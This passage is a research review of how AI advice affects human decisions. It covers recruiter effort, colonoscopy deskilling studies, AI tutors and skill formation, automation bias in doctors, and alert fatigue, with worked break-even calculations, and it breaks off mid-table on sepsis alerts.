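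No group did worse than the recruiters without AI, so the experiment did not find impairment. Popular accounts have misreported this. Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence* says that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with no AI (quoted in Collins, 2024, *Human-AI collaboration*).

The timings don't fit the title's image of people falling asleep very well either. Recruiters with the 85% AI spent about as long on each application as recruiters with no AI. Those with the 75% AI took ten seconds longer than any other group, although they did not open significantly more sections of the applications. A mediocre AI may have made people think harder, but there is no sign that a good one made them look at the applications less than they would have without it.

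The agreement figures are also hard to reconcile with the accuracy figures. If recruiters agreed with the 75%-accurate AI only 53% of the time and were still right 75.4% of the time, they must have rejected almost all of its wrong recommendations and nearly a third of its right ones. Recruiters who were right 72% of the time by themselves would have to be remarkably good at spotting the AI's mistakes to do that.

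Collins also points out that the instructions differed in more than the accuracy figure. Recruiters were told that the 85% AI had performed "very well" and made "a few mistakes", while the 75% AI had performed "well" and made "some mistakes". They may have responded to this wording. If so, describing a good AI more modestly would solve the problem of reduced effort without making the AI worse. Collins expects the effect on time to replicate but doubts that the effect on accuracy would.

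The larger loss in this experiment was relative to the AI working alone. The better of the two imperfect AIs would have been right 85% of the time by itself, but recruiters using it were right only 74% of the time. Recruiters overruled even the perfect AI about 15% of the time, and were wrong every time they did. Experienced recruiters gained 10.9 points from the perfect AI, compared with 16.8 for inexperienced ones. These recruiters trusted an accurate adviser too little, which is nearly the opposite of relying on it without checking.

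Crowding out is therefore better established as a theory than as a cause of worse decisions. There is more direct evidence that people search less when software is searching too. In an eye-tracking experiment cited by several of the colonoscopy papers below, doctors' eyes moved a shorter distance across the screen when an AI was marking possible growths. Looking less for an hour doesn't necessarily make doctors worse at looking, but doing it every day might.

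### Polish doctors on the days without AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's work is the *adenoma detection rate*, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients whose doctors have higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

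*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish clinics that in late 2021 introduced an AI for spotting growths. The clinics were in a randomised trial, so the AI switched itself on for some days and off for others. The researchers could therefore compare examinations done without AI in the three months before it arrived with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 8 to 39 years of experience.

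Before the AI arrived, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations, or 28.4%. Afterwards, on days without AI, they found them in 145 of 648, or 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for patients' age, sex and symptoms made little difference: the odds of finding an adenoma were still about 31% lower. The number of advanced adenomas (those most likely to become cancer) found per examination did not change.

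If the AI caused this drop, then accurate advice made experienced doctors worse when they worked without it. But the study didn't randomly assign doctors or clinics to AI exposure, and other things changed at the same time. On 1 January 2022, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, and the clinics used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382 over a period of similar length. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas for reasons the adjustment missed, or busier doctors may have hurried. Budzyń and colleagues had no record of how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which would have helped distinguish these explanations. The two clinics with the highest detection rates beforehand also had the largest drops, which would be expected if some of their earlier success had been luck.

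A further reason for doubt is that doctors using AI also found adenomas in a smaller share of examinations, 25.3% compared with 28.4% before the AI arrived, although the difference isn't statistically significant. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that randomised trials may exaggerate the benefit of AI because the doctors in the comparison group have already lost skill. A change in the patients would also explain why detection fell both with and without AI.

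Even if the AI was responsible, "deskilling" may be the wrong word. When discussing other explanations, Budzyń and colleagues themselves argue that the skills of such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much in so short a time. A change of habit is more plausible. Doctors used to waiting for the AI to draw a box on the screen may keep waiting when the AI is off, and that habit should be easier to reverse than a lost skill. In a letter, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call the change "skill reallocation", because doctors who rely on the AI to spot growths may turn their attention to other parts of the examination. In their reply, Budzyń and colleagues described their study as a source of hypotheses and called for trials to test them.

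### Follow-up studies in Norway and Japan

The closest follow-up found no lasting loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The researchers counted examinations that found at least one growth of 5 mm or more, a measure that doesn't require a laboratory to confirm the type of growth. Mori also worked on the Polish study.

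| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly better or worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. For the experienced doctors, who are the better comparison with the Polish doctors, the odds of finding a growth afterwards were 0.93 times what they had been before, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.12. That interval excludes an effect as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69, but it includes some smaller losses. Several of the inexperienced doctors did fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase, so the result for that group is less certain.

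Both studies may be right. Pedersen and colleagues measured performance after doctors had stopped using AI altogether, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. A bad habit could persist while doctors still use AI on some days and disappear once they stop. The AI also didn't improve the experienced Norwegian doctors' performance while they had it, so they may never have come to depend on it or lost skill by using it.

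*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura and colleagues, 2025) studied a Japanese hospital that installed AI in half of its examination rooms. Detection without AI did not decline over three years, and doctors who were good at finding adenomas beforehand even seemed to improve. The study covered only one hospital, and the research team included developers of the AI, as the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025) acknowledges. Doctors may also have improved for other reasons over the three years, which could hide a loss of skill from using AI.

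Doctors can maintain a steady detection rate while missing more of the dangerous growths. In the letter *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), critics of the Japanese study pointed out that doctors found significantly more adenomas of 6 mm and above in the rooms without AI, and more than twice as many invasive cancers. They suggest that the AI draws attention to tiny growths at the expense of dangerous ones. If they are right, this is a clear case of crowding out, because the AI's marks would be correct and doctors would still miss the dangerous growths. However, the hospital did not randomise patients, and the researchers matched the two groups statistically afterwards, so differences between the patients could also explain the results.

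### Students with AI tutors

The doctors in these studies were experienced and had already learned the skill, but students and trainees may never learn it if an AI does the work they would have learned from. Researchers can study this more easily than skill loss, because they can randomly assign students to use AI and then test them without it.

Testing people without AI is essential for detecting lost skill. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), an overview of the research, reports that experiments have repeatedly found that AI improves people's performance on a task while their later unaided performance stays the same or gets worse. The results vary widely with how people use the AI. The overview also cautions that nobody has shown that AI is eroding learning on a large scale, because data from everyday AI use record what people produce but not what they can do alone.

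Some randomised trials have found that students learn more with AI tutors. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) found that lessons with its AI tutor in Sierra Leone raised mathematics scores by 0.26 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the 50th to the 60th percentile.

The Sierra Leone trial covered 1,763 students in 48 classrooms. Half the classrooms, chosen at random, used the tutor in about half of their mathematics lessons for eight weeks. Students had little opportunity to hand over their work to the tutor, because teachers set the goals and wrote the opening questions, students worked with the tutor in pairs, and the class then discussed what it had learned. The tutor asked guiding questions in 76% of its messages and gave direct solutions in 2%. Google was evaluating its own product, but it registered its analysis in advance and paid an outside company to write and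 run the tests. The estimate is imprecise, with an interval from 0.03 to 0.49. Students who were already good at mathematics gained the most.

In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), university teachers designed their own ways of using AI, and their students' scores rose by 0.32 standard deviations, mostly on supervised pen-and-paper exams. Neither this trial nor the one in Sierra Leone compared guided with unguided use of AI, so we can't tell how much the teachers' guidance contributed to the results.

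One experiment that did vary how freely students could use an AI tutor found no benefit from restricting it. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, randomly assigned 334 university students preparing for a paid exam to a textbook alone, a tutor they could use only after reading by themselves, or a tutor they could use throughout. Access to the tutor raised scores by 0.23 standard deviations and did not reduce the effort students put into reading. Students with unrestricted access did better than those who had to read first. The restriction may matter less than the students' strong reason to learn, since they would sit the exam without help and earn money for doing well.

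### Programmers and puzzle solvers

Programmers on the job have a weaker incentive to learn, since their employer usually wants working code quickly. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin randomly assigned 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar software library with or without an AI assistant. Those with the assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for the others, and did not finish their tasks significantly faster. Participants who asked the AI to explain things tended to score better than those who let it write the code. The experiment covered a single session, so it does not show how skills develop over a career.

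*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) provides longer-term evidence from competitive programming. It followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025, and looked for signs of AI use in their practice records. Stronger signs went with slower growth in skill among most users, but not among those who also took part in elite student contests. Some elite competitors whose practice had shifted towards AI did better in contests that ban it. People who are serious about a contest without AI have reason to use it for learning, but the study is observational, and the elite competitors might have improved anyway.

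*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found a similar split in a laboratory experiment with logic puzzles. Participants solved puzzles alone, then with simulated AI help on request, then alone again. They asked for help more often when it was cheaper, and those who asked did worse in the final round, though this may be because weaker solvers asked more often. Still, all three studies are consistent with the idea that the harm comes from using AI in place of one's own reasoning, and that people can use the same AI without that harm.

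### When lost skill harms the team

Losing a skill isn't always a problem. Van de Sande and colleagues compare AI with calculators and autopilots, and argue that shifting skills becomes unsafe only if institutions fail to preserve the abilities people need when the AI is unavailable, works badly or gives misleading advice.

The model from the previous section gives a sense of the stakes. Suppose a person's unaided accuracy falls from 84.1% to 69.1%. If the person and the AI share no evidence and the person weighs the advice correctly, the team's accuracy changes as follows:

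| AI available | Team before the loss of skill | Team after it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1% | 69.1% |
| Right 84.1% of the time | 92.1% | 86.8% |
| Right 97.7% of the time | 98.7% | 98.0% |

The same loss of skill lowers performance by 15 points when there is no AI, by 5 when the AI is as good as the person used to be, and by less than 1 when the AI is excellent. How much the loss matters therefore depends on how often people have to work without AI. In the randomised trials that Budzyń and colleagues cite, AI raised adenoma detection by 8.1 points on average. If both that gain and the Polish loss of 6.0 points on days without AI are real, a clinic would need to use AI in at least 43% of its colonoscopies to find adenomas in more patients overall. A hospital with AI in every room would hardly notice the loss until the system failed or a doctor moved to a hospital without AI.

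The table's last row is too reassuring if the AI's few errors are serious. It counts every mistake equally and relies on the person still weighing the AI's advice correctly after losing skill. To overrule an AI that is right 97.7% of the time, a person needs to recognise the unusual case in which it is wrong. A doctor who has stopped searching the bowel systematically will miss a flat, pale growth that the AI doesn't mark.

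## Following the adviser when it is wrong

People who rely on an adviser will sometimes repeat its mistakes. Researchers usually blame automation bias, the tendency to give the adviser too much weight. This can lead to two kinds of error. A *commission error* is acting on wrong advice, as when a doctor withholds a safe drug because of a false alert. An *omission error* is missing a problem because the adviser did not flag it.

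Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, measured both in 120 Australian medical students near the end of their degrees. Each student prescribed drugs for nine invented patients, and each patient's list included one drug that was clearly dangerous for that patient. The software gave no alerts for three patients, flagged the dangerous drug for another three, and missed it but flagged a safe drug for the last three.

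| Share of cases in which students... | No alerts | Correct alerts | Incorrect alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed the dangerous drug | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| Withheld a safe drug | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |

The researchers had told the students that the alerts were occasionally wrong and to always check them against the software's built-in drug reference. Students were still much more likely to miss the dangerous drug when the alerts were incorrect than when they had no alerts.

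People can follow wrong advice without having automation bias. Suppose a doctor choosing between two diagnoses is 60% sure of one, and an adviser that is right 90% of the time, using separate evidence, prefers the other. The doctor should switch, because the chance that the first diagnosis is correct is now only about 14%. Over many such cases, even a doctor who weighs the advice perfectly will sometimes follow it when it is wrong. To demonstrate automation bias in the strict sense, researchers need to show that people follow the adviser more than its record justifies.

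### Doctors trained to question the AI

The best-known recent experiment, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2026), tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult diagnostic recommendations from GPT-4o as well as conventional resources. The researchers randomly assigned half the physicians to receive recommendations without errors. For the other half, they inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

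Three physicians scored the participants' reasoning without knowing which group each answer came from. The average score was 84.9% with error-free recommendations and 73.3% with the flawed set, a difference of 14.0 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Participants' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with the error-free set and 76.1% with the flawed one. These averages include the three cases in which both groups had good advice. If the errors affected scores only in the other three, they lowered those scores by about 23 points before adjustment. Participants didn't have to look at the recommendations, and only about 70% in each group did, according to NEJM Clinician.

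The trial shows that wrong advice can still mislead doctors after a 20-hour course. It can't show whether the course helped, because every participant had taken it. It also can't show whether the doctors with the flawed set did worse than they would have alone, because no group worked without the AI.

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied that any wrong information would have this effect, whatever its source. A doctor given a wrong laboratory result or a colleague's mistaken opinion would also do worse, and nobody would call that automation bias.

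*Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) tested whether doctors respond differently to advice when they think it comes from an AI. The researchers showed chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine, with accurate advice for six cases and inaccurate advice for two. Human experts wrote all the advice, but some participants were told that it came from an AI and others that it came from an experienced radiologist. Inaccurate advice led to far more wrong diagnoses in both groups of doctors. Radiologists rated the advice as worse when they thought an AI had produced it, but the label made no significant difference to either group's diagnoses.

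This supports the reply, but other research complicates it. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, a follow-up with the same materials, all the advice was correct, and doctors were more accurate when it was labelled as coming from AI. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) calls the effect of the advice's source unsettled, and cites a finding that people penalise machine experts more than human ones for the same error rate.

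An experiment to settle this would give doctors the same right and wrong advice, labelled as coming from an AI, a colleague or a textbook, while another group worked without advice. If wrong advice did more damage under the AI label than under the others, the damage would be specific to automation. The group without advice would show whether any of the advice made doctors perform worse than they would alone. The doctors would also need to know how often each source is right, because otherwise there would be no way to judge how much they should have trusted it.

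### When the patients' outcomes contradict the AI

The doctors in these experiments did not find out whether the advice was right. In two further experiments, *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether people who said they worked as doctors, 223 in all, would stop following a bad adviser once they saw the results.

Participants treated 60 invented patients for an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of them highly sensitive to a new drug and half less sensitive, but the labels were unrelated to who recovered. After deciding whether to give each patient the drug, participants immediately learned whether that patient had recovered. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, 70% recovered with or without it. At the end, participants rated how well the drug worked for each group, from 0 to 100.

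| Experiment | AI's label | Patients treated | Average rating of the drug | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: drug works | Highly sensitive | 89% | 69.5 | 50 |
| 1: drug works | Less sensitive | 56% | 51.0 | 50 |
| 2: drug is useless | Highly sensitive | 78% | 67.6 | 0 |
| 2: drug is useless | Less sensitive | 37% | 47.2 | 0 |

Part of the explanation is that by following the label, the doctors saw little of the evidence against it. In the first experiment, they left only about three of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few to learn how often such patients recover without the drug. But this can't be the whole explanation, because in the second experiment doctors treated about 11 of the "less sensitive" patients, left about 19 untreated, and still gave a useless drug an average rating of 47.

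That rating also shows that the AI didn't cause all of the error. People tend to credit a treatment when most patients get better anyway, and no group in these experiments worked without labels. Only the gap of about 20 points between the two groups of patients can be attributed to the label. Vinas and colleagues also acknowledge that the task was very artificial. Doctors knew nothing about each patient except the label, and didn't know whether anyone had validated the AI. It was reasonable to give the label some weight at first, but not to keep trusting it after 60 results. That continued trust suggests that the feedback missing from most human-AI experiments won't always be enough to correct for bad advice.

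### Does experience protect people?

Experienced doctors should find it easier to recognise wrong advice. In the standard reference on this, *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on BI-RADS, the scale radiologists use to report how suspicious a breast image is. A supposed AI suggested a rating for each image. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

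| Radiologists | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced radiologists were much better at resisting wrong suggestions than less experienced ones, but did almost equally well when the suggestions were right. These figures don't show how much the wrong suggestions lowered anyone's accuracy because, as Diagnostic Imaging reported, the researchers didn't compare them with radiologists reading without the AI. Their setup may also have produced an unusually large effect. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a later Milan study in which researchers shifted 30% of an AI's ratings by one category without telling the radiologists. The radiologists followed the altered advice in about a third of cases.

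A small study of brain scans supports the finding about experience and does include readings without AI. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, an AI wrongly marked normal blood vessels as possible aneurysms, which are dangerous bulges in an artery. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI but only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the AI.

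Both studies concern false alarms or wrong ratings, which a skilled reader can examine and reject. When an AI misses something, the reader has nothing on the screen to reject, and experience may help less. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tested ten readers from the British breast-screening programme who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers assessed 60 mammograms alone and, six weeks later, the same 60 with a commercial AI. On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%. On the 14 normal mammograms that it wrongly marked, they did better, with specificity rising from 21% to 39%. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one of these normal cases, in which six of the ten readers saw a suspicious area when working alone but only two did with the AI, even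 though it had put three marks on the images. The marks had low scores, which may have reassured the readers.

Everyone in this study read without the AI first. If readers had become more reluctant to call women back by the second round for some other reason, they would also have missed more cancers and raised fewer false alarms. Eye-tracking provides some evidence that the AI was responsible, since readers' eyes settled on fewer points per second when they looked at cancers the AI had missed. But the rate fell only from 0.47 to 0.44, so readers may have looked at some of these cancers and failed to recognise them. Lyell and colleagues describe similar findings from other fields, where people made automation errors even though they had looked at all the information they needed.

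### From a cost to a balance

These experiments show that wrong advice is costly, but an adviser that is usually right also brings gains. Suppose a group of doctors is right 75% of the time alone, 85% of the time when they see right advice and 60% when they see wrong advice. Their overall accuracy then varies with the adviser's:

| Adviser is right | Doctors with the adviser | Change from working alone |
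|---|---|---|
| 50% | 72.5% | −2.5 points |
| 60% | 75.0% | None |
| 80% | 80.0% | +5.0 points |
| 95% | 83.8% | +8.8 points |

Here right advice raises accuracy by 10 points and wrong advice lowers it by 15, so the adviser helps if it is right more than 60% of the time. In general, if right advice raises accuracy by G points and wrong advice lowers it by L, the adviser helps when it is right more than L / (G + L) of the time. This formula assumes that people working alone would be equally accurate on the cases the adviser gets right and the cases it gets wrong. It also assumes that G and L stay the same as the adviser improves. In practice L may grow, because people trust a better adviser more.

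Calculating the break-even point requires both G and L. Most experiments with inserted errors have no group working unaided, so they measure only the gap between performance with right advice and with wrong advice, which is G + L. In the example, the gap is 25 points. If right advice gained 20 points and wrong advice lost 5, the adviser would help if it were right more than 20% of the time. With the gain and loss reversed, it would have to be right more than 80% of the time. The results of Qazi, Gaube and Dratsch and their colleagues are compatible with either case.

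Lyell and colleagues did include cases without alerts, so the calculation is possible. The share of dangerous drugs that students missed fell by 40.8 percentage points with correct alerts and rose by 28.7 with incorrect ones. By this measure, the alerts break even when they are right in 41% of cases. Harada, Katsukura and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses*, cite an earlier finding that automation can worsen performance when it is less than 70% reliable. The formula suggests that the threshold varies by task.

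Studies need an unaided group to measure how much wrong advice influences people, because some people would give the same wrong answers without it. In an experiment by Harada and colleagues, 22 doctors in Japan read 16 written cases and gave up to three possible diagnoses for each. Half the doctors also saw an AI's list of ten possible diagnoses for each case, which left out the correct one in eight cases. In those eight, 56% of the diagnoses from doctors who saw the list were on it, compared with about 41% of the diagnoses from doctors who didn't see it. Seeing the list therefore accounts for roughly 15 of the 56 percentage points.

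Compatible findings can look contradictory if the harm done by an AI's mistakes is confused with its overall effect. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, the breast radiologist Pesapane compares the study by Taib and colleagues with another that the same journal published a week later, in which AI helped general radiologists find more cancers. Pesapane argues that the human reader reconciles the two results. A simpler explanation is the choice of cases. Taib and colleagues deliberately included many cases that the AI got wrong, among them 14 of the 40 cancers, which it missed, and reported what happened on those cases. An AI could cause all the losses they found and still help overall if it made such mistakes rarely enough.

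*Warning people about the risk of AI error*, an experiment with 175 students who classified invented tissue samples, found that a warning made them adopt less of an AI's bias. But a warning that makes people discount all advice equally also reduces the gains from correct advice. If it halved both G and L in the doctors' example, the break-even point would stay at 60%, but an adviser that is right 80% of the time would raise accuracy by 2.5 points instead of 5. Warnings are more useful if they help people recognise the cases where the adviser is likely to be wrong.

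### When an adviser above break-even still does harm

An adviser's errors may be concentrated in one kind of case. Suppose it is right about 90% of patients and always wrong about the other 10%, who have an unusual form of a disease. With the figures above, the doctors' overall accuracy rises from 75% to 82.5%, but their accuracy for patients with the unusual form falls from 75% to 60%. In Vicente and Matute's *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023), a simulated AI classified 50 of 60 tissue samples correctly but was always wrong about samples with one particular mix of dark and light cells, and people took on its bias.

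Real systems can have similar weak spots. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) examines an AI that recommends fluids and blood-pressure drugs for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Using the records of 6,928 patients, it estimates that following the AI would have led to better outcomes overall than the doctors' original decisions. This advantage disappeared in some kinds of complex cases, such as those where reasonable treatments varied widely, and doctors probably want help most in such cases.

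Sivaraman and colleagues gave 228 American critical-care physicians up to six complex cases, and the physicians handled AI advice better than the experiments on diagnosis might suggest. Working alone, they chose a treatment that an expert panel considered optimal 47.1% of the time. Always following the AI's single recommendation would have achieved only 31.8%, but physicians who saw it chose an optimal treatment 56.3% of the time. The improvement over working alone was not significant, but there was no sign of harm. Physicians who saw the recommendation did pick that exact treatment more often than unaided physicians, even when it was poor. But they also tended to adjust the dose or combination slightly when the recommendation was poor, and the adjusted treatments were often optimal. A few said the advice had made them think harder about the patient. Adjusting poor advice may work better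 for treatment than for diagnosis, because a small change can correct a slightly wrong dose, whereas a wrong diagnosis may give no clue to the correct one.

Advice can also do more harm than good when the errors it causes are more serious than those it prevents. In the doctors' example, if each error caused by wrong advice did five times as much damage as each error prevented by right advice, the adviser would have to be right 88% of the time to break even, instead of 60%. The break-even point also depends on which errors are counted. In the prescribing experiment, the alerts were wrong for half the patients who had them, but on average they still reduced the share of dangerous drugs that students missed from 49% to 43%. If only those errors count, the break-even point is 41%. However, the alerts also led students to withhold many safe drugs. If both mistakes count equally, students made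 about 57 errors per 100 patients without alerts and 78 with them, and the break-even point rises to 67%. Missing a dangerous drug is usually worse than withholding a safe one, so the appropriate break-even point is probably between these two.

When several people check the same case, sharing an adviser can also make the group less accurate, because it may lead them all to make the same mistake. Suppose two doctors read each scan, either can call the patient back, and each finds 75% of cancers alone. If their mistakes are independent, both miss a cancer 6.25% of the time. Suppose that with the same AI, each doctor finds 85% of the cancers it marks and 60% of those it misses. The pair then misses 2.25% of the cancers that the AI marks and 16% of those that it doesn't. If the AI marks 65% of cancers, each doctor's sensitivity rises from 75% to 76.25%, so a test of one doctor at a time would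 show a slight improvement, but the pair now misses about 7.1% of cancers instead of 6.25%. The AI has to mark at least 71% of cancers for a pair of readers to benefit, and at least 80% for a group of three.

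## Alert fatigue and the cost of false alarms

Hospital staff who receive alerts all day can start to dismiss correct advice, whereas the people in the previous section often followed wrong advice. *Alert fatigue* means that people respond less to alerts after seeing many that needed no action. Alerts for rare events are especially likely to cause it, because most of these alerts are false even when the adviser is accurate.

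### Why most alerts for a rare event are false

Suppose a hospital monitors 1,000 patients for a condition that 2% of them have. An alert with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity flags 16 of the 20 patients with the condition and 98 of the 980 without it. Its positive predictive value is therefore 16/114, or 14%. The alert is informative, since a flagged patient's risk is seven times the average, but a nurse who checks the flagged patients will find that about six in seven do not have the condition.

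The hospital could choose a stricter threshold. In this comparison, the response rates are invented:

| | Looser alert | Stricter alert |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80% | 60% |
| Specificity | 90% | 98% |
| True alerts | 16 | 12 |
| False alerts | 98 | About 20 |
| Positive predictive value | 14% | 38% |
| Share of alerts that staff act on | 40% | 85% |
| True cases that staff act on | 6.4 | 10.2 |

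The stricter alert detects fewer cases, but staff act on more of them. They would have to act on 64% of the looser alerts to do as well. Acting on a case doesn't always help the patient, as the trial of alerts for acute kidney injury found.

The calculation assumes that staff dismiss true and false alerts equally often. If they can tell the two apart, a low response rate may do no harm. Someone who recognised every false alert would still dismiss 86% of the looser alerts, so a high override rate doesn't prove that people are ignoring alerts they should act on.

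### Complying with alarms and relying on silence

The absence of an alert is also a kind of advice. Meyer's *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* distinguishes *compliance*, which means acting when there is an alarm, from *reliance*, which means taking no precautions when there isn't one. Compliance should depend on the positive predictive value, and reliance on how often there is no hazard when there is no alarm. In the example, the looser alert misses 4 of the 20 cases and the stricter one misses 8. Relying on silence may still seem safe, because with either alert more than 99% of the patients who aren't flagged are free of the condition.

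Suppose nurses find half of all cases on their ordinary rounds, whether or not the alert flags them. Without alerts, they find 10 of the 20. With alerts, the number they find depends on how they treat everyone else:

| Patients the nurses still check on their rounds | Cases found with the looser alert | Cases found with the stricter alert |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, as before | 13.2 | 15.1 |
| Only patients whose alerts they dismissed | 11.2 | 11.1 |
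| Nobody | 6.4 | 10.2 |

If nurses stop checking patients without an alert, the stricter alert loses its advantage. If they also stop checking patients whose alerts they dismissed, the looser alert makes detection worse, and they find 6.4 cases instead of 10. Alerts can make detection worse only if they displace something staff were already doing. In laboratory experiments, frequent false alarms have often made people less willing to assume that all is well when there is no alarm, which could offer some protection.

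### Choosing a threshold for the team

In *Systems with Human Monitors* (1985), Sorkin and Woods studied automated alarms in settings such as flight decks and power plant control rooms. Designers usually set an alarm's threshold to get the best balance of detections and false alarms from the alarm alone. Sorkin and Woods modelled the alarm and its human monitor as two noisy detectors with partly correlated errors, and showed that this threshold is not the best one for the two together. They concluded that designers could greatly improve the team's performance by accounting for the operator's workload.

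Even with the best thresholds, an alert may add little. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, calculated the most that a person can gain from a yes-or-no alert based on independent information. Their results are in units of sensitivity, converted here to accuracy on a task where half the cases are real. A person who is right 69% of the time could reach at most about 74% with an equally accurate alert, and about 71% with an alert that is right only 60% of the time. With an alert that is right 84% of the time, the maximum is about 85%, so the person adds almost nothing.

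Like Agarwal and colleagues, Meyer and Kuchar found that automation neglect is harmless by itself. But in both models, ignoring advice takes no time or effort. In a hospital, someone has to read an alert before dismissing it, which leaves less time for other patients.

### Why people override alerts

*Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (Alruwaili, Ugwu and Ugwu, 2026) reports that doctors consistently override more than 90% of drug-interaction warnings. It describes alert fatigue as progressive desensitisation, in which people respond less to alerts as they see more of them. Another explanation is overload, in which people receive too many alerts to pick out the useful ones. A hospital might redesign or retire old alerts to counter desensitisation, but would need to cut uninformative alerts to reduce overload.

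Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tested both explanations using the records of 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York. The median clinician received more than 4,000 reminders a year about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and accepted 19% of them. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of warnings about drug interactions and allergies.

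The evidence favoured overload. Each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30% lower acceptance rate. About a quarter of reminders repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year, and each increase of five percentage points in this share was associated with a 10% lower acceptance rate. The number of patients or visits a clinician had in a year made no detectable difference. Acceptance peaked early and then declined for only one of six newly introduced reminders. That reminder was for flu vaccination, and later in the season more patients had probably already been vaccinated elsewhere.

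Six reminders are weak evidence against desensitisation, especially among clinicians who already received thousands a year. Ancker and colleagues cite a trial of alerts that prompted doctors to recruit patients for research, in which the response rate fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. They also cite a review that found no relationship across studies between the number of alerts and the share that doctors overrode.

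The effect of repetition is hard to separate from that of low predictive value. Ancker and colleagues had more than a million alerts, too many to review for usefulness, so they used repetition as a proxy for uninformative alerts. Clinicians who dismissed a reminder the first time dismissed 88% of its repeats, compared with 52% for those who had accepted it. The difference could reflect fatigue, but a clinician who had a good reason to decline the first reminder may still have that reason when it repeats.

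Falling override rates can be misleading too. In another study that Ancker and colleagues cite, a hospital retired irrelevant drug alerts, and pharmacists went from overriding 93% of alerts to 86%. If the retired alerts had made up half the total and pharmacists had always overridden them, removing them would have produced this drop even if pharmacists treated the remaining alerts the same way as before. To show that fatigue had eased, the researchers would need to compare responses to the same useful alerts before and after the change.

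More recent research suggests that timing also matters. In interviews for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, staff said they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's chart for another purpose. The review *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* found that alerts from wearable monitors had mainly negative effects in 30 of 48 studies, and that staff sometimes disabled the alarms.

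### Sepsis alerts since 2021

Epic Systems, whose record-keeping software many American hospitals use, released a sepsis prediction model in 2018 that hundreds of hospitals adopted. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan reported that the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases there, even though it raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients. The model's AUC in outside tests ranged from 0.47, worse than guessing, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

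Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared the two versions on 227,091 patient visits at four American health systems:

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
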